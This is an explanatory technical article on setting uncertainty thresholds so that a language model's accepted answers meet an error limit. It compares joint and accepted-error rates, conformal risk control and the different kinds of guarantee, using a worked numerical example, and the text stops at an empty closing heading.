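# Controlling the error rate among answers that pass an uncertainty threshold

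## Selective answering and the calibration set

Selective answering lets a question-answering system decline some questions so that the answers it gives contain fewer errors. It is also called selective prediction, selective classification or classification with a reject option in machine learning. Typically, a language model produces one answer per question, and a gate then compares the answer's uncertainty score with a threshold. If the score is at or below the threshold, the user receives the answer. Otherwise the system abstains, and the question may go to a person or a slower model.

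The practical difficulty is choosing the threshold. A clinic might tolerate one error in every twenty answers it receives, and want as many answers as that limit allows. It can't determine the right threshold from the model or the score alone. The usual remedy is to run the system on questions with known answers, count the wrong answers that would pass each candidate threshold, and allow for sampling error.

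### The parts of the system

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe the arrangement for language models. The model is frozen, meaning that the same model runs with the same decoding settings during calibration and in use. It may still sample its answers at random, so that they vary from run to run, as long as the sampling method does not change. An estimator computes an uncertainty score U for each answer, and the system treats the model as more certain when U is lower.

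Most uncertainty scores for language models come from one of three sources. A token-probability score rises as the model assigns lower probability to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model gives when asked, and the uncertainty score is one minus that probability.

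A labelling rule then marks each answer right (E = 0) or wrong (E = 1) against a reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, comparing the chosen options is enough. Open-ended answers need a looser criterion, such as word overlap or equivalent meaning. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) requires this rule to be fixed before calibration and kept unchanged afterwards. Every error rate depends on the rule. For example, if an automatic grader marks some wrong answers as right, a measured error rate of 5% includes only the errors that the grader detects.

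The calibration set consists of labelled questions held out from training and used only to set the threshold. Running the frozen system on N questions yields N pairs (U, E), each consisting of a score U and a label E. The simplest methods for setting a threshold need only these pairs, so they work with any model and any score.

### Rates and assumptions

The acceptance rate at a threshold t is the share of all questions that the system answers, P(U ≤ t). The accepted-error rate is the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system accepted it:

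R(t) = P(E = 1 | U ≤ t) = P(E = 1 and U ≤ t) / P(U ≤ t)

The ratio is defined only if the system accepts some answers. Papers also call R(t) the selective risk or the selection-conditioned error rate. The error limit, alpha, is the highest R(t) the user will tolerate. Both rates are properties of the whole population of questions, so we can only estimate them from a calibration set.

In selective classification, "coverage" means the acceptance rate. In conformal prediction, a related family of methods that return a set of candidate answers, it means the probability that the set contains the right answer. A selective system with 90% coverage answers nine questions in ten and may get many of them wrong, while a conformal method with 90% coverage returns sets that miss the right answer one time in ten. Papers on selective answering often use conformal tools, so both meanings can appear in the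 same paper.

Estimates from the calibration set apply to future questions only under an assumption about how the two are related. The stronger assumption is that all questions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed population. The weaker assumption is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Questions drawn without replacement from a finite exam bank are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what remains in the bank. Dong and Shinnou assume exchangeability, but their proof also uses a binomial distribution for the number of errors among accepted answers, which relies on independence, so a user of their method should check the i.i.d. condition. A calibration set of last year's questions may satisfy neither condition if users have since begun to ask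 about other things.

### From Chow's rule to language models

Selective answering predates the everyday use of neural networks. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), studied systems that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. He derived the optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule. The system rejects an observation x if the probability of the most likely class given x falls below a threshold. As the threshold rises, rejections increase and errors decrease, and the best setting depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Their formula gives the error rate over all observations, including rejected ones, so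 it differs from R(t).

Chow assumes that the underlying probabilities are known. One minus the largest class probability is then the exact chance that the classification is wrong, and the error at any threshold can be calculated by integration. With a trained model, the underlying probabilities are unknown, and the score is at best an approximation of the chance of error.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the subject its present vocabulary. It defines a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier f paired with a selection function g that determines whether f's output is accepted. Coverage is the average of g over the population, and risk is the average loss on accepted examples, which for right-or-wrong labels is R(t). The paper calls the relation between them the risk-coverage trade-off. At one end, the system answers everything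 and has the error rate of ordinary classification. At the other end, it must never err, and the paper proves that for linear classifiers there are data distributions under which any learner that guarantees zero error has to reject practically everything. Very low error limits can also leave many questions unanswered.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using an algorithm that searches for a threshold on a trained network's confidence. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of later work on language models, recommends studying abstention as a general capability that spans tasks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent large evaluations in which current models abstain poorly across many kinds of unanswerable question, and earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction-tuning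 transfers poorly between domains. A threshold applied outside the model requires no retraining, but its performance is limited by the quality of the confidence score.

### A running example

In this invented example, an operator has 1,000 calibration questions and has fixed five candidate thresholds, t1 to t5, before looking at any label. The operator wants the error rate among accepted answers to be at most alpha = 5%. The operator also sets a failure probability, delta, of 5%. This is the chance the operator will tolerate that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold whose true error rate among accepted answers is above alpha.

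| Threshold | Accepted answers | Errors among them | Acceptance rate | Observed error rate | Error rate among answers added since the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 100 | 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% (1 of 100) |
| t2 | 200 | 4 | 20% | 2.0% | 3.0% (3 of 100) |
| t3 | 400 | 16 | 40% | 4.0% | 6.0% (12 of 200) |
| t4 | 600 | 42 | 60% | 7.0% | 13.0% (26 of 200) |
| t5 | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20.0% | 39.5% (158 of 400) |

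The fourth and fifth columns give the trade-off curve between acceptance and error. At t5 the system answers every question and gets 20% wrong. Tightening the threshold to t3 cuts the observed error rate to 4%, but the system then declines 600 questions, 416 of which the model would have answered correctly. The curve crosses the 5% limit somewhere between t3 and t4. If the 26 errors between those thresholds were evenly spaced, the crossing would be at about 450 accepted answers, but the operator has no candidate threshold there.

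*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to use such a curve. An operator can fix an error limit and maximise acceptance, or fix a minimum acceptance rate and minimise error. With a 5% error limit, t3 is the loosest candidate threshold whose observed error rate complies. An operator who must answer at least 60% of questions would choose t4, with an error rate of around 7%.

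An accepted-error rate is an average over all answers below the threshold, and the answers nearest the threshold are usually wrong more often than that average. At t3 the overall rate is 4.0%, but the last column shows that the rate among the 200 accepted answers nearest the threshold is 6.0%, which is above the limit. Lower error rates among the more certain answers bring the average down. Meeting an error limit therefore describes the accepted answers as a group and does not certify any individual answer.

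Loosening the threshold never lowers the acceptance rate, because a looser threshold accepts every answer that a stricter one does. However, it can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers. If a model is very confident in a few wrong answers, errors cluster among the lowest uncertainty scores, and the strictest thresholds can have the highest error rates.

### Why a good ranking does not fix the error rate

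The score in the example is fairly good by a common standard, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer looks more certain than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The example has an AUROC of about 0.77 if answers from the same row of the table are treated as ties.

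An AUROC of 0.77 does not determine the error rate at any threshold. In the example, the gate at t3 passes 384 of the 800 right answers (48%) and 16 of the 200 wrong ones (8%), so 4% of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the same system now faces harder questions and gets half of them wrong, but the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are distributed as before. The AUROC is still 0.77, because it compares the scores of right and wrong answers and does not depend on how many there are of each. But out of 1,000 questions, the gate at t3 now passes 240 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which raises the accepted-error rate to 14%.

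Two uncertainty scores can have the same AUROC and the same accuracy but different risk-coverage curves. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) constructs a toy case of 20 predictions in which the areas under the two curves differ. This can happen because the AUROC gives ranking mistakes the same weight whether they occur among the most certain answers or the least certain.

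The numerical value of a score is no better guide. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order of the scores. Squaring every probability, for instance, keeps the same ranking but changes which answers pass a cut-off of 0.9.

Real scores are often far from the actual accuracy. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave 554 answers in an image-based placement task with an average token-based confidence of 0.973. If that confidence had been accurate, about 15 answers would have been wrong, but 258 were. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a model's probabilities by a factor fitted to data to make them less extreme, lowered the average confidence to 0.531, close to the true accuracy of 53%. It hardly changed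 the ranking of the answers. The AUROC was 0.644 before and 0.623 after, a difference well within sampling noise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The two have almost identical AUROCs, 0.756 and 0.758, but only the probe's probabilities are close to the observed frequencies. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and forecasts stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

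A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies. Perfect calibration would solve the threshold problem, because R(t) would equal the average of one minus the confidence over the accepted answers. But stronger models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

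Calibration alone does not make a score useful either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy. If every answer in the running example had a confidence of 0.80, the score would be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would accept either all 1,000 answers or none. A gate using this score could not reach a 5% error rate without rejecting every answer.

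The score therefore only has to rank the answers, which is all Geifman and El-Yaniv require of it. The error rate can be estimated from labelled data. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), refitting stated confidence on a calibration set cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032 across four models, but no such refit could improve the weak ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60.

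The operator can set a threshold without using the probabilities, by counting errors among the accepted calibration answers, as in the table. These counts are subject to sampling error. If the true accepted-error rate at t3 were exactly 5%, we would expect 20 errors among 400 accepted answers, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a count of 16 would not be unusual. The operator therefore cannot tell from the observed 4.0% whether t3 meets the limit.

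## Choosing which error rate to bound

An operator can apply a 5% error limit to the accepted answers or to all questions. At t4 in the running example, the 42 errors are 7% of the 600 accepted answers but 4.2% of the 1,000 questions, so t4 meets the limit only if it applies to all questions. Published methods for abstaining language models differ in which rate they bound, and their summaries do not always make this clear.

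### Two rates with the same numerator

The joint error rate, J(t), is the probability that the system answers a question and gets it wrong:

J(t) = P(E = 1 and U ≤ t)

This is the numerator in the definition of R(t), so

R(t) = J(t) / P(U ≤ t)

The accepted-error rate is the joint error rate divided by the acceptance rate. In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio from two yes-or-no variables for each question, whether the answer is accepted and whether it is both accepted and wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* calls the joint error rate, J(t), the generalized risk.

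A limit on J(t) therefore allows an accepted-error rate as high as the limit divided by the acceptance rate. If the limit is 5% and the system answers 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of its answers may be wrong. If it answers 10% of questions, up to half its answers may be wrong, and if it answers 5%, all of them may be. Keeping R(t) at or below 5% also keeps J(t) at or below 5%, because J(t) is R(t) multiplied by the acceptance rate, which is at most 1. The two rates are equal only when the system answers every question or makes no errors on the questions it answers.

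J(t) and R(t) also differ when the system answers nothing. In that case R(t) is undefined and J(t) is zero, so a system that always abstains meets any limit on the joint error rate. A joint error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

### Who needs which rate

Someone who sees only the accepted answers needs to know R(t). A doctor reading an answer already knows that it passed the threshold, and the questions the system declined do not make that answer more likely to be right. Dong and Shinnou argue for this reason that a selective system's guarantee should apply to the answers it returns. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets the same target for systems that must give one answer per question.

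An operator who pays for each wrong answer across all traffic may need to bound J(t). If every wrong answer costs the same and abstaining costs nothing, the expected cost per question is J(t) times the cost of a wrong answer. With 10,000 questions a day and a J(t) of 4.2%, the operator should expect 420 wrong answers a day. A complaints team that can handle 500 a day has enough capacity, and its workload does not depend on the number of right answers.

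The choice is less simple if right answers also have value. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that gives 1 − τ for each right answer, subtracts τ for each wrong one, gives 0 for abstaining, and averages over all questions. That average equals the acceptance rate multiplied by (1 − R(t) − τ), so it is positive only if the share of right answers among those accepted exceeds τ. With τ = 0.95, the running example scores 0.006 at t2, 0.004 at t3 and −0.012 at t4. Although t4 meets a 5% joint limit, an operator using this score would do better to switch the system off, which scores 0. Of the five thresholds, t2 scores highest, because 6% of the answers between t2 and t3 are wrong, which is above the break-even rate of 5%. An operator who measures performance over all questions may therefore still need to know the error rate among accepted answers.

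A limit on R(t) forces some abstention however good the score is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a system whose emitted outputs have an average loss of at most alpha must abstain on at least (μ − alpha)/(M − alpha) of questions, where μ is the average loss without abstention and M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for right-or-wrong labels. In the running example μ is 0.20, so the minimum is 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. With a perfect ranking, a 5% joint limit would require almost the same abstention, 15%. With the actual score, on the observed rates, the operator declines 40% of questions under the joint limit and 60% under the limit on R(t). Most of that 20-point gap therefore comes from the imperfect ranking.

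### Conformal risk control

The joint error rate is the easier of the two to bound, and the standard tool is conformal risk control. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents the method, which is designed to keep the expected loss on a new example below a chosen limit. The loss must have a known maximum and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. For a gate, a more cautious setting is a lower threshold. The most cautious setting must also keep the loss within the limit on every example, and it does here because the operator can always decline everything.

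For the joint error rate, the procedure is as follows:

1. Define the loss for a question as 1 if the system answers it wrongly, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The expected loss at threshold t is then J(t).
2. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted errors among the n calibration questions.
3. Add 1 to the count, as though the next question will be an accepted error, and divide by n + 1.
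4. Choose the loosest threshold at which the result is at most alpha. If no threshold qualifies, decline everything.

| Threshold | Accepted answers | Errors | Observed J(t) | (Errors + 1)/1,001 | Observed R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 100 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| t2 | 200 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| t3 | 400 | 16 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| t4 | 600 | 42 | 4.2% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| t5 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

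With alpha at 5%, the procedure selects t4, where (42 + 1)/1,001 is about 4.3%. The system accepts 600 answers, and 42 of them (7%) are wrong. The method's guarantee holds, but a user who took the 5% as a limit on the error rate among accepted answers would be misled.

The proof requires that tightening the threshold never raises the loss on any question. Suppose the operator could also see the next question's label, and chose the loosest threshold at which accepted errors made up at most 5% of all 1,001 questions. If the questions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the new question's expected loss at this hypothetical threshold is the average over all 1,001, which is at most 5%. The real procedure runs without the new label and counts the new question as an accepted error, so its threshold is never looser than the hypothetical one. Because tightening the threshold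 cannot raise the loss, the expected loss at the real threshold is also at most 5%.

Adding 1 makes very little difference. When the data are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties at any fixed value, an operator free to place the threshold anywhere gets an expected loss of at least alpha − 2/(n + 1), according to Angelopoulos and colleagues. For 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% limit, that is 4.8%. A finer choice of thresholds would let the operator in the example use nearly the whole allowance of 49 errors. If the errors between t4 and t5 are evenly spaced, the seven additional errors come with about 18 additional answers, and the observed accepted-error rate rises to 7.9%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid procedure of this kind, but it too bounds an expected loss that can only fall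 as the operator becomes more cautious.

The expectation averages over both the calibration set and the new question, so a particular calibration set can still produce a threshold whose true joint error rate is above 5%.

### What conformal abstention guarantees

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal risk control to the language model Gemini Pro. The system takes the model's most likely response and samples ten more at random. It then asks the model how many of the ten agree with the first response, and abstains if the expected number is below a threshold. The paper states a bound on the "hallucination rate", which it describes as a proportion of hallucinations "in the responses". A reader could easily take this to mean R(t).

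Under the paper's formal definition, the bounded error rate is J(t). The loss is 1 when the system answers and its response fails to match the reference, and 0 otherwise. This loss is averaged over all queries, including those on which the system abstains. The paper's high-probability variants place a confidence bound on the same loss, so they also limit J(t).

Dividing the average test loss in the experiments by the fraction of questions answered (one minus the abstention rate) gives an approximate error rate among accepted answers. The table uses the largest calibration sets, which have 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere) and 800 for TriviaQA (trivia questions). The "agreement" score is the expected number of matching responses, and the "log-probability" score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its response.

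| Data set | Score | Limit on J(t) | Measured J(t) | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | Agreement | 10% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences | Agreement | 5% | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences | Log-probability | 5% | 3.8% | 38.6% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA | Agreement | 10% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA | Agreement | 20% | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16.0% |

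The measured joint error rate is within its limit in every row. The last column, the error rate among accepted answers, is approximate because it is a ratio of averages over ten calibration samples, but it varies much more than the joint rate. The two rates are close when the system answers most questions. In the fourth row, the system declines about two thirds of the questions, and roughly one in five accepted answers is wrong, even though the nominal limit is 10%.

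Another TriviaQA result shows that a system can satisfy a joint limit by declining to answer. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues replaced the expected number of matches with a plain count, the calibrated system declined every test question at the 10% limit, so its measured loss was zero.

### Why set coverage does not answer the question

Conformal prediction sets can come with a similar-sounding guarantee of 95% coverage, which means that the set contains the right answer 95% of the time, averaged over calibration sets and new questions. Papers call this "marginal" coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that it is a special case of conformal risk control in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the right answer. To build the sets from 1,000 calibration questions, the operator scores the right answer to each question, with lower scores for answers that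 look more plausible, and takes the 951st smallest score as the cut-off. The set for a new question contains every candidate answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

Larger prediction sets can raise coverage without any improvement in the model. Suppose a model's first choice is right 80% of the time. Adding second and third choices may raise coverage to 95%, but a user who acts on the first choice alone will still be wrong 20% of the time. The LEC and COIN papers both object that prediction sets often contain wrong candidates, and both calibrate a threshold for a single answer instead.

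An operator might try to get round this by answering only when the set has a single candidate. That does not carry the 95% over to the accepted answers either. Take 1,000 questions with these results:

| Set returned | Questions | Sets that miss the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 200 | 50 |
| Several candidates | 800 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

Coverage is 95%, but 25% of the single-candidate answers are wrong. Coverage still limits this error rate indirectly. Wrong single-candidate answers count as misses, so they can't exceed 5% of all questions, which is again a limit on a joint error rate. Since 20% of questions have a single candidate, the accepted-error rate can be at most 5%/20% = 25%, which the example reaches.

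### Why the accepted-error rate is harder to bound

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions and accepts ten of its answers, two of which are wrong. The accepted-error rate is 20% and the joint error rate is 2%. If the operator loosens the threshold and the system accepts ten more answers, all right, the accepted-error rate falls to 10% while the joint error rate stays at 2%.

Loosening the threshold cannot lower the joint rate, J(t). It can raise or lower the accepted-error rate, R(t), which moves towards the error rate of the newly accepted answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* explains the difference by the weight of a single error. If the system accepts k answers to N questions, each accepted error adds 1/k to R(t), but 1/N to J(t) regardless of k.

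In the running example, the observed R(t) happens to rise at every step, from 1% at t1 to 20% at t5. In the TriviaQA results above, however, the accepted-error rate is lower under the looser limit. The system answers 88.5% of questions under that limit, with an accepted-error rate of 16.0%, and 34.7% under the tighter limit, with a rate of 20.5%. The difference may be due to chance, since the test set had only 200 questions and the system accepted about 69 of them under the tighter limit. Still, tightening the threshold may not always help an operator who finds too many errors.

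Rewriting the accepted-error rate as an average loss over all questions does not remove the difficulty. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of alpha to each declined question, 0 to each accepted right answer and 1 to each accepted wrong answer. Provided that the system accepts something, the average loss is at most alpha exactly when R(t) is at most alpha. With a 5% limit, accepting a wrong answer raises its loss from 0.05 to 1, and accepting a right answer lowers its loss from 0.05 to 0. A tighter threshold can therefore raise the loss by declining right answers, so the last step of the proof of conformal risk control, which requires that tightening never raise the loss, fails.

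Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses that do not consistently rise or fall with the threshold, the procedure produces an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the operator sets. They constructed those losses to make the method fail, and it should perform far better with a score that ranks answers reasonably well, but the original theorem does not bound the expected loss in either case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) repairs the method by restricting the threshold to a grid, and Angelopoulos does so by measuring how far the chosen threshold moves when one example changes.

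## Choosing what the guarantee averages over

A claim that the accepted-error rate is "at most 5%" can mean several things, because a procedure chooses the threshold T using a random calibration set D. A different D could have given a different T, so T is random, and so is R(T), the true error rate among the answers that the deployed system gives.

Suppose the observed rates in the running example are the true ones, and the operator picks the loosest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%. With the calibration set in the table, the operator picks t3. With a fresh set of 1,000 questions, the operator would pick t4 about 3% of the time, and the error rate among answers that pass would then be 7%. Since the operator cannot determine the true rates from the counts alone, a useful guarantee has to hold whatever those rates are.

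### The high-probability guarantee

P_D( R(T) ≤ alpha ) ≥ 1 − delta

With probability at least 1 − delta over draws of the calibration set D, the chosen threshold T has an accepted-error rate R(T) of at most alpha. Only D is random here, because R(T) already averages over new questions. Once the operator has drawn D, R(T) is a fixed but unknown number. The COIN paper by Wang and colleagues writes the guarantee as one probability inside another. The inner probability is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and the outer is the chance that the inner probability is at most alpha.

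This suits a buyer who calibrates once and deploys once. With alpha and delta both at 5%, at most one calibration set in twenty leads to a threshold with an error rate above the limit, so the buyer can have 95% confidence in the procedure that set their threshold. The guarantee covers the long-run error rate, so a particular run of answers can still exceed the limit. If R(T) is exactly 5%, there is a 13% chance that eight or more of the next 100 accepted answers are wrong.

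A procedure can also satisfy the guarantee by returning no threshold. Dong and Shinnou make this explicit by bounding the probability that either no threshold passes or R(T) is at most alpha. The failure probability is therefore taken over all calibration sets, including those that yield no threshold, and it can be much higher among those that do yield one. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A system is wrong 40% of the time whatever its uncertainty score, the limit on the error rate is 20%, and the only candidate threshold accepts every answer. The threshold passes a test on 20 questions only if all 20 answers are right, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. The procedure therefore fails far less than 5% of the time, but whenever the threshold passes,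 its error rate is 40%. An operator who kept drawing new calibration sets until one passed would end up using that threshold.

### The calibration-averaged guarantee

E_D[ J(T) ] / E_D[ A(T) ] ≤ alpha, where A(t) = P(U ≤ t) is the acceptance rate

One possible guarantee is that the expected number of accepted errors, divided by the expected number of accepted answers, is at most alpha. Both expectations average over calibration sets and new questions. LEC is designed to provide this guarantee, but Wang, Ye and colleagues construct a case in which its published rule lets the ratio exceed alpha.

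Suppose that the limit is 10% and that calibration sets come in two equally common kinds:

| Calibration sets | Acceptance rate | Accepted-error rate | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 12% | 6% |
| The other half | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 30% | – | 3% |

The calibration-averaged rate is 0.03/0.30 = 10%, so the guarantee holds, but half of all deployments have a 12% error rate among accepted answers. A buyer with one of those thresholds will not see the rate fall to 10% as more questions arrive, because the average includes calibration sets that the buyer never drew. In this example, the buyer can detect the problem from the acceptance rate, since any system that accepts half its questions has the 12% error rate.

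The average also doesn't limit how many deployments exceed 10%. Suppose nine calibration sets in ten lead to a threshold that accepts 10% of questions with 15% errors, and the tenth leads to one that accepts 50% with 1% errors. Then 90% of deployments are over the limit, but the calibration-averaged rate is 0.014/0.14, which is again 10%, because the remaining deployments give more answers and so have more weight in the average.

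The guarantee is more useful to someone who calibrates many times. A supplier that calibrates separately for hundreds of clients with similar traffic can use it to bound the error rate across all clients' accepted answers combined. An operator who draws a fresh calibration set every week can do the same across weeks, as long as the kind of questions doesn't change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the stability paper that Learn then Test, a method with a high-probability guarantee, may be preferable for a single fixed deployment.

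Neither guarantee implies the other. In the example with the 40% error rate, the high-probability guarantee holds, but the system answers only when its calibration set passes, so its calibration-averaged rate is 40%, twice the limit.

Readers can't tell which guarantee a paper offers just from seeing "1 − delta" in its abstract. The stability paper uses one set of labelled questions to certify a safe starting threshold and a second set to choose the final one. Its 1 − delta is the probability over draws of the first set, while the error rate is still averaged over draws of the second. Lin and Dong also target an error rate averaged over calibration sets, but their result holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. They warn readers not to present it as a finite-sample guarantee or as one that holds for a given calibration set.

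### The false discovery rate over a batch

Some operators collect questions and decide together which answers to release. Let K be the number of answers accepted from a batch of m questions, and V the number of those that are wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee is

E[ V / max(1, K) ] ≤ alpha

Jin and Candès (2022) use this definition in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates. The expectation averages over the calibration data and the whole batch, including its unknown labels. The maximum in the denominator makes the proportion zero when the system selects nothing.

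For a buyer with one calibration set and one batch, the guarantee is that the share of wrong answers averages at most alpha over repeated draws of both. The share in their own batch may be larger. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Candès, 2026) gives high-probability upper bounds on the share of errors in that particular batch. The bounds hold for all thresholds at once, so the operator may choose a threshold after looking at the data.

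The FDR averages a ratio, whereas the calibration-averaged guarantee divides one average by another. The difference is easiest to see at a fixed threshold with independent questions. Whenever the system accepts something, the expected share of errors is R(t), and otherwise the share counts as zero, so

FDR = R(t) × [ 1 − (1 − A(t))^m ]

At t4 in the running example, taking the observed rates as true, R(t) is 7% and A(t) is 60%:

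| Batch size, m | Chance that the system accepts at least one answer | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 6.9% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 7.0% |

For a batch of one, the FDR is the joint error rate, J(t). An operator who handles questions one at a time could therefore meet a 5% FDR limit at t4 while 7% of the answers given are wrong. The ratio of expectations at t4 is 7% for every batch size.

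Bai and Jin (2026) observe in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* that their batch measure, which extends the FDR to graded losses, approaches the risk conditional on acceptance as the batch grows. Even with large batches, though, the FDR can differ from the ratio of expectations if the threshold varies from one calibration set to the next. In the case above with two equally common kinds of calibration set, the FDR for very large batches is the average of 12% and 0%, or 6%, while the ratio of expectations is 10%. They differ because the FDR weights all batches equally, while the ratio weights all accepted answers equally. If the errors came with the stricter threshold instead, so that the system accepted either 50% of questions with no errors or 10% with a 12% error rate, the FDR would still be 6% but the ratio would fall to 2%.

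Empty selections can only lower the FDR. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead the system to decline everything, and the other half lead to an 8% error rate among accepted answers. For large batches the FDR is 4%, which meets a 5% limit, but every user who receives answers gets them from a system that is wrong 8% of the time. The ratio of expectations is 8%, because empty selections add nothing to its numerator or denominator.

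### A guarantee within each group

All three guarantees so far can hide differences between kinds of question. Suppose that of the 400 answers accepted at t3, 300 are about appointments, 4 of them wrong, and 100 are about drug doses, 12 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 4%, but the rate for drug doses is 12%.

Let G be the group a question belongs to, and R_g(t) = P(E = 1 | U ≤ t, G = g) the accepted-error rate within group g. If each group has its own threshold T_g, a high-probability guarantee for every group is

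P_D( R_g(T_g) ≤ alpha for every g ) ≥ 1 − delta

The calibration set is still the random part, but it now determines several thresholds. The "for every g" belongs inside the probability because all the thresholds must stay within the limit at once. With five groups and a 5% failure probability for each, the chance that at least one threshold breaks the limit can reach about 23% if the failures are independent. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, therefore divide delta by the number of groups, which for five groups would mean 1% each.

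A buyer can then apply the limit to each group separately. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it stays within the limit even if the mix of groups changes, as long as the kind of questions within each group stays the same.

A guarantee for each group requires more data, since each group needs its own calibration examples. *Available Guardrails* (2026) distinguishes a certificate's validity from its availability, meaning whether a finite calibration set can yield a certificate for each group. The groups also cannot be as small as single questions. For prediction sets, *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact coverage guarantee for each prompt is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions.

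### Two meanings of "marginal"

In probability, "marginal" means averaged over some variable instead of conditional on it. In papers on selective answering, that variable may be whether the answer is accepted, in which case the rate counts all questions, or it may be the calibration set. A guarantee can therefore be conditional on acceptance and still marginal over calibration sets.

LEC's guarantee is of this kind. The LEC paper by Wang and colleagues defines its error rate as "the marginal error probability of a prediction after it has been selected", which is conditional on acceptance. The paper calls its result a "marginal guarantee" because the probability covers both the calibration set and the test question. The COIN paper describes its guarantees as "conditional risk guarantees". Despite the different wording, both papers bound the error rate among accepted answers. LEC averages over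 the calibration set, while COIN's bound holds with high probability for the threshold chosen from that set.

| Rate that the method bounds | Average over calibration sets | High probability over calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate, over all questions | Conformal risk control | High-probability variants of conformal abstention |
| Accepted-error rate | LEC (target) | COIN (target) |

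The marginal coverage of prediction sets is marginal in both senses. In a drug-screening data set where only 3% of compounds are active against HIV, Jin and Candès selected every compound whose 90%-coverage set contained only the label "active". About 80% of the selections were wrong, and even at 99% coverage more than 35% were. Salem and colleagues use "marginal" in a third sense, for a guarantee that does not hold group by group.

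"FDR" is also an unreliable label. The COIN paper uses it for R(t), the true error rate at a threshold. In the LEC paper's plots, it means the observed share of errors among accepted test answers. Dong and Shinnou call R(t) the "marginal false discovery rate", a standard name for a ratio of expectations, which differs from the FDR that Jin and Candès control. Method names can mislead too. Salem and colleagues describe conformal risk control as a high-probability method based on a confidence bound for the error rate among accepted answers, but the procedure Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name bounds an expected loss.

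### Reading a paper's claim

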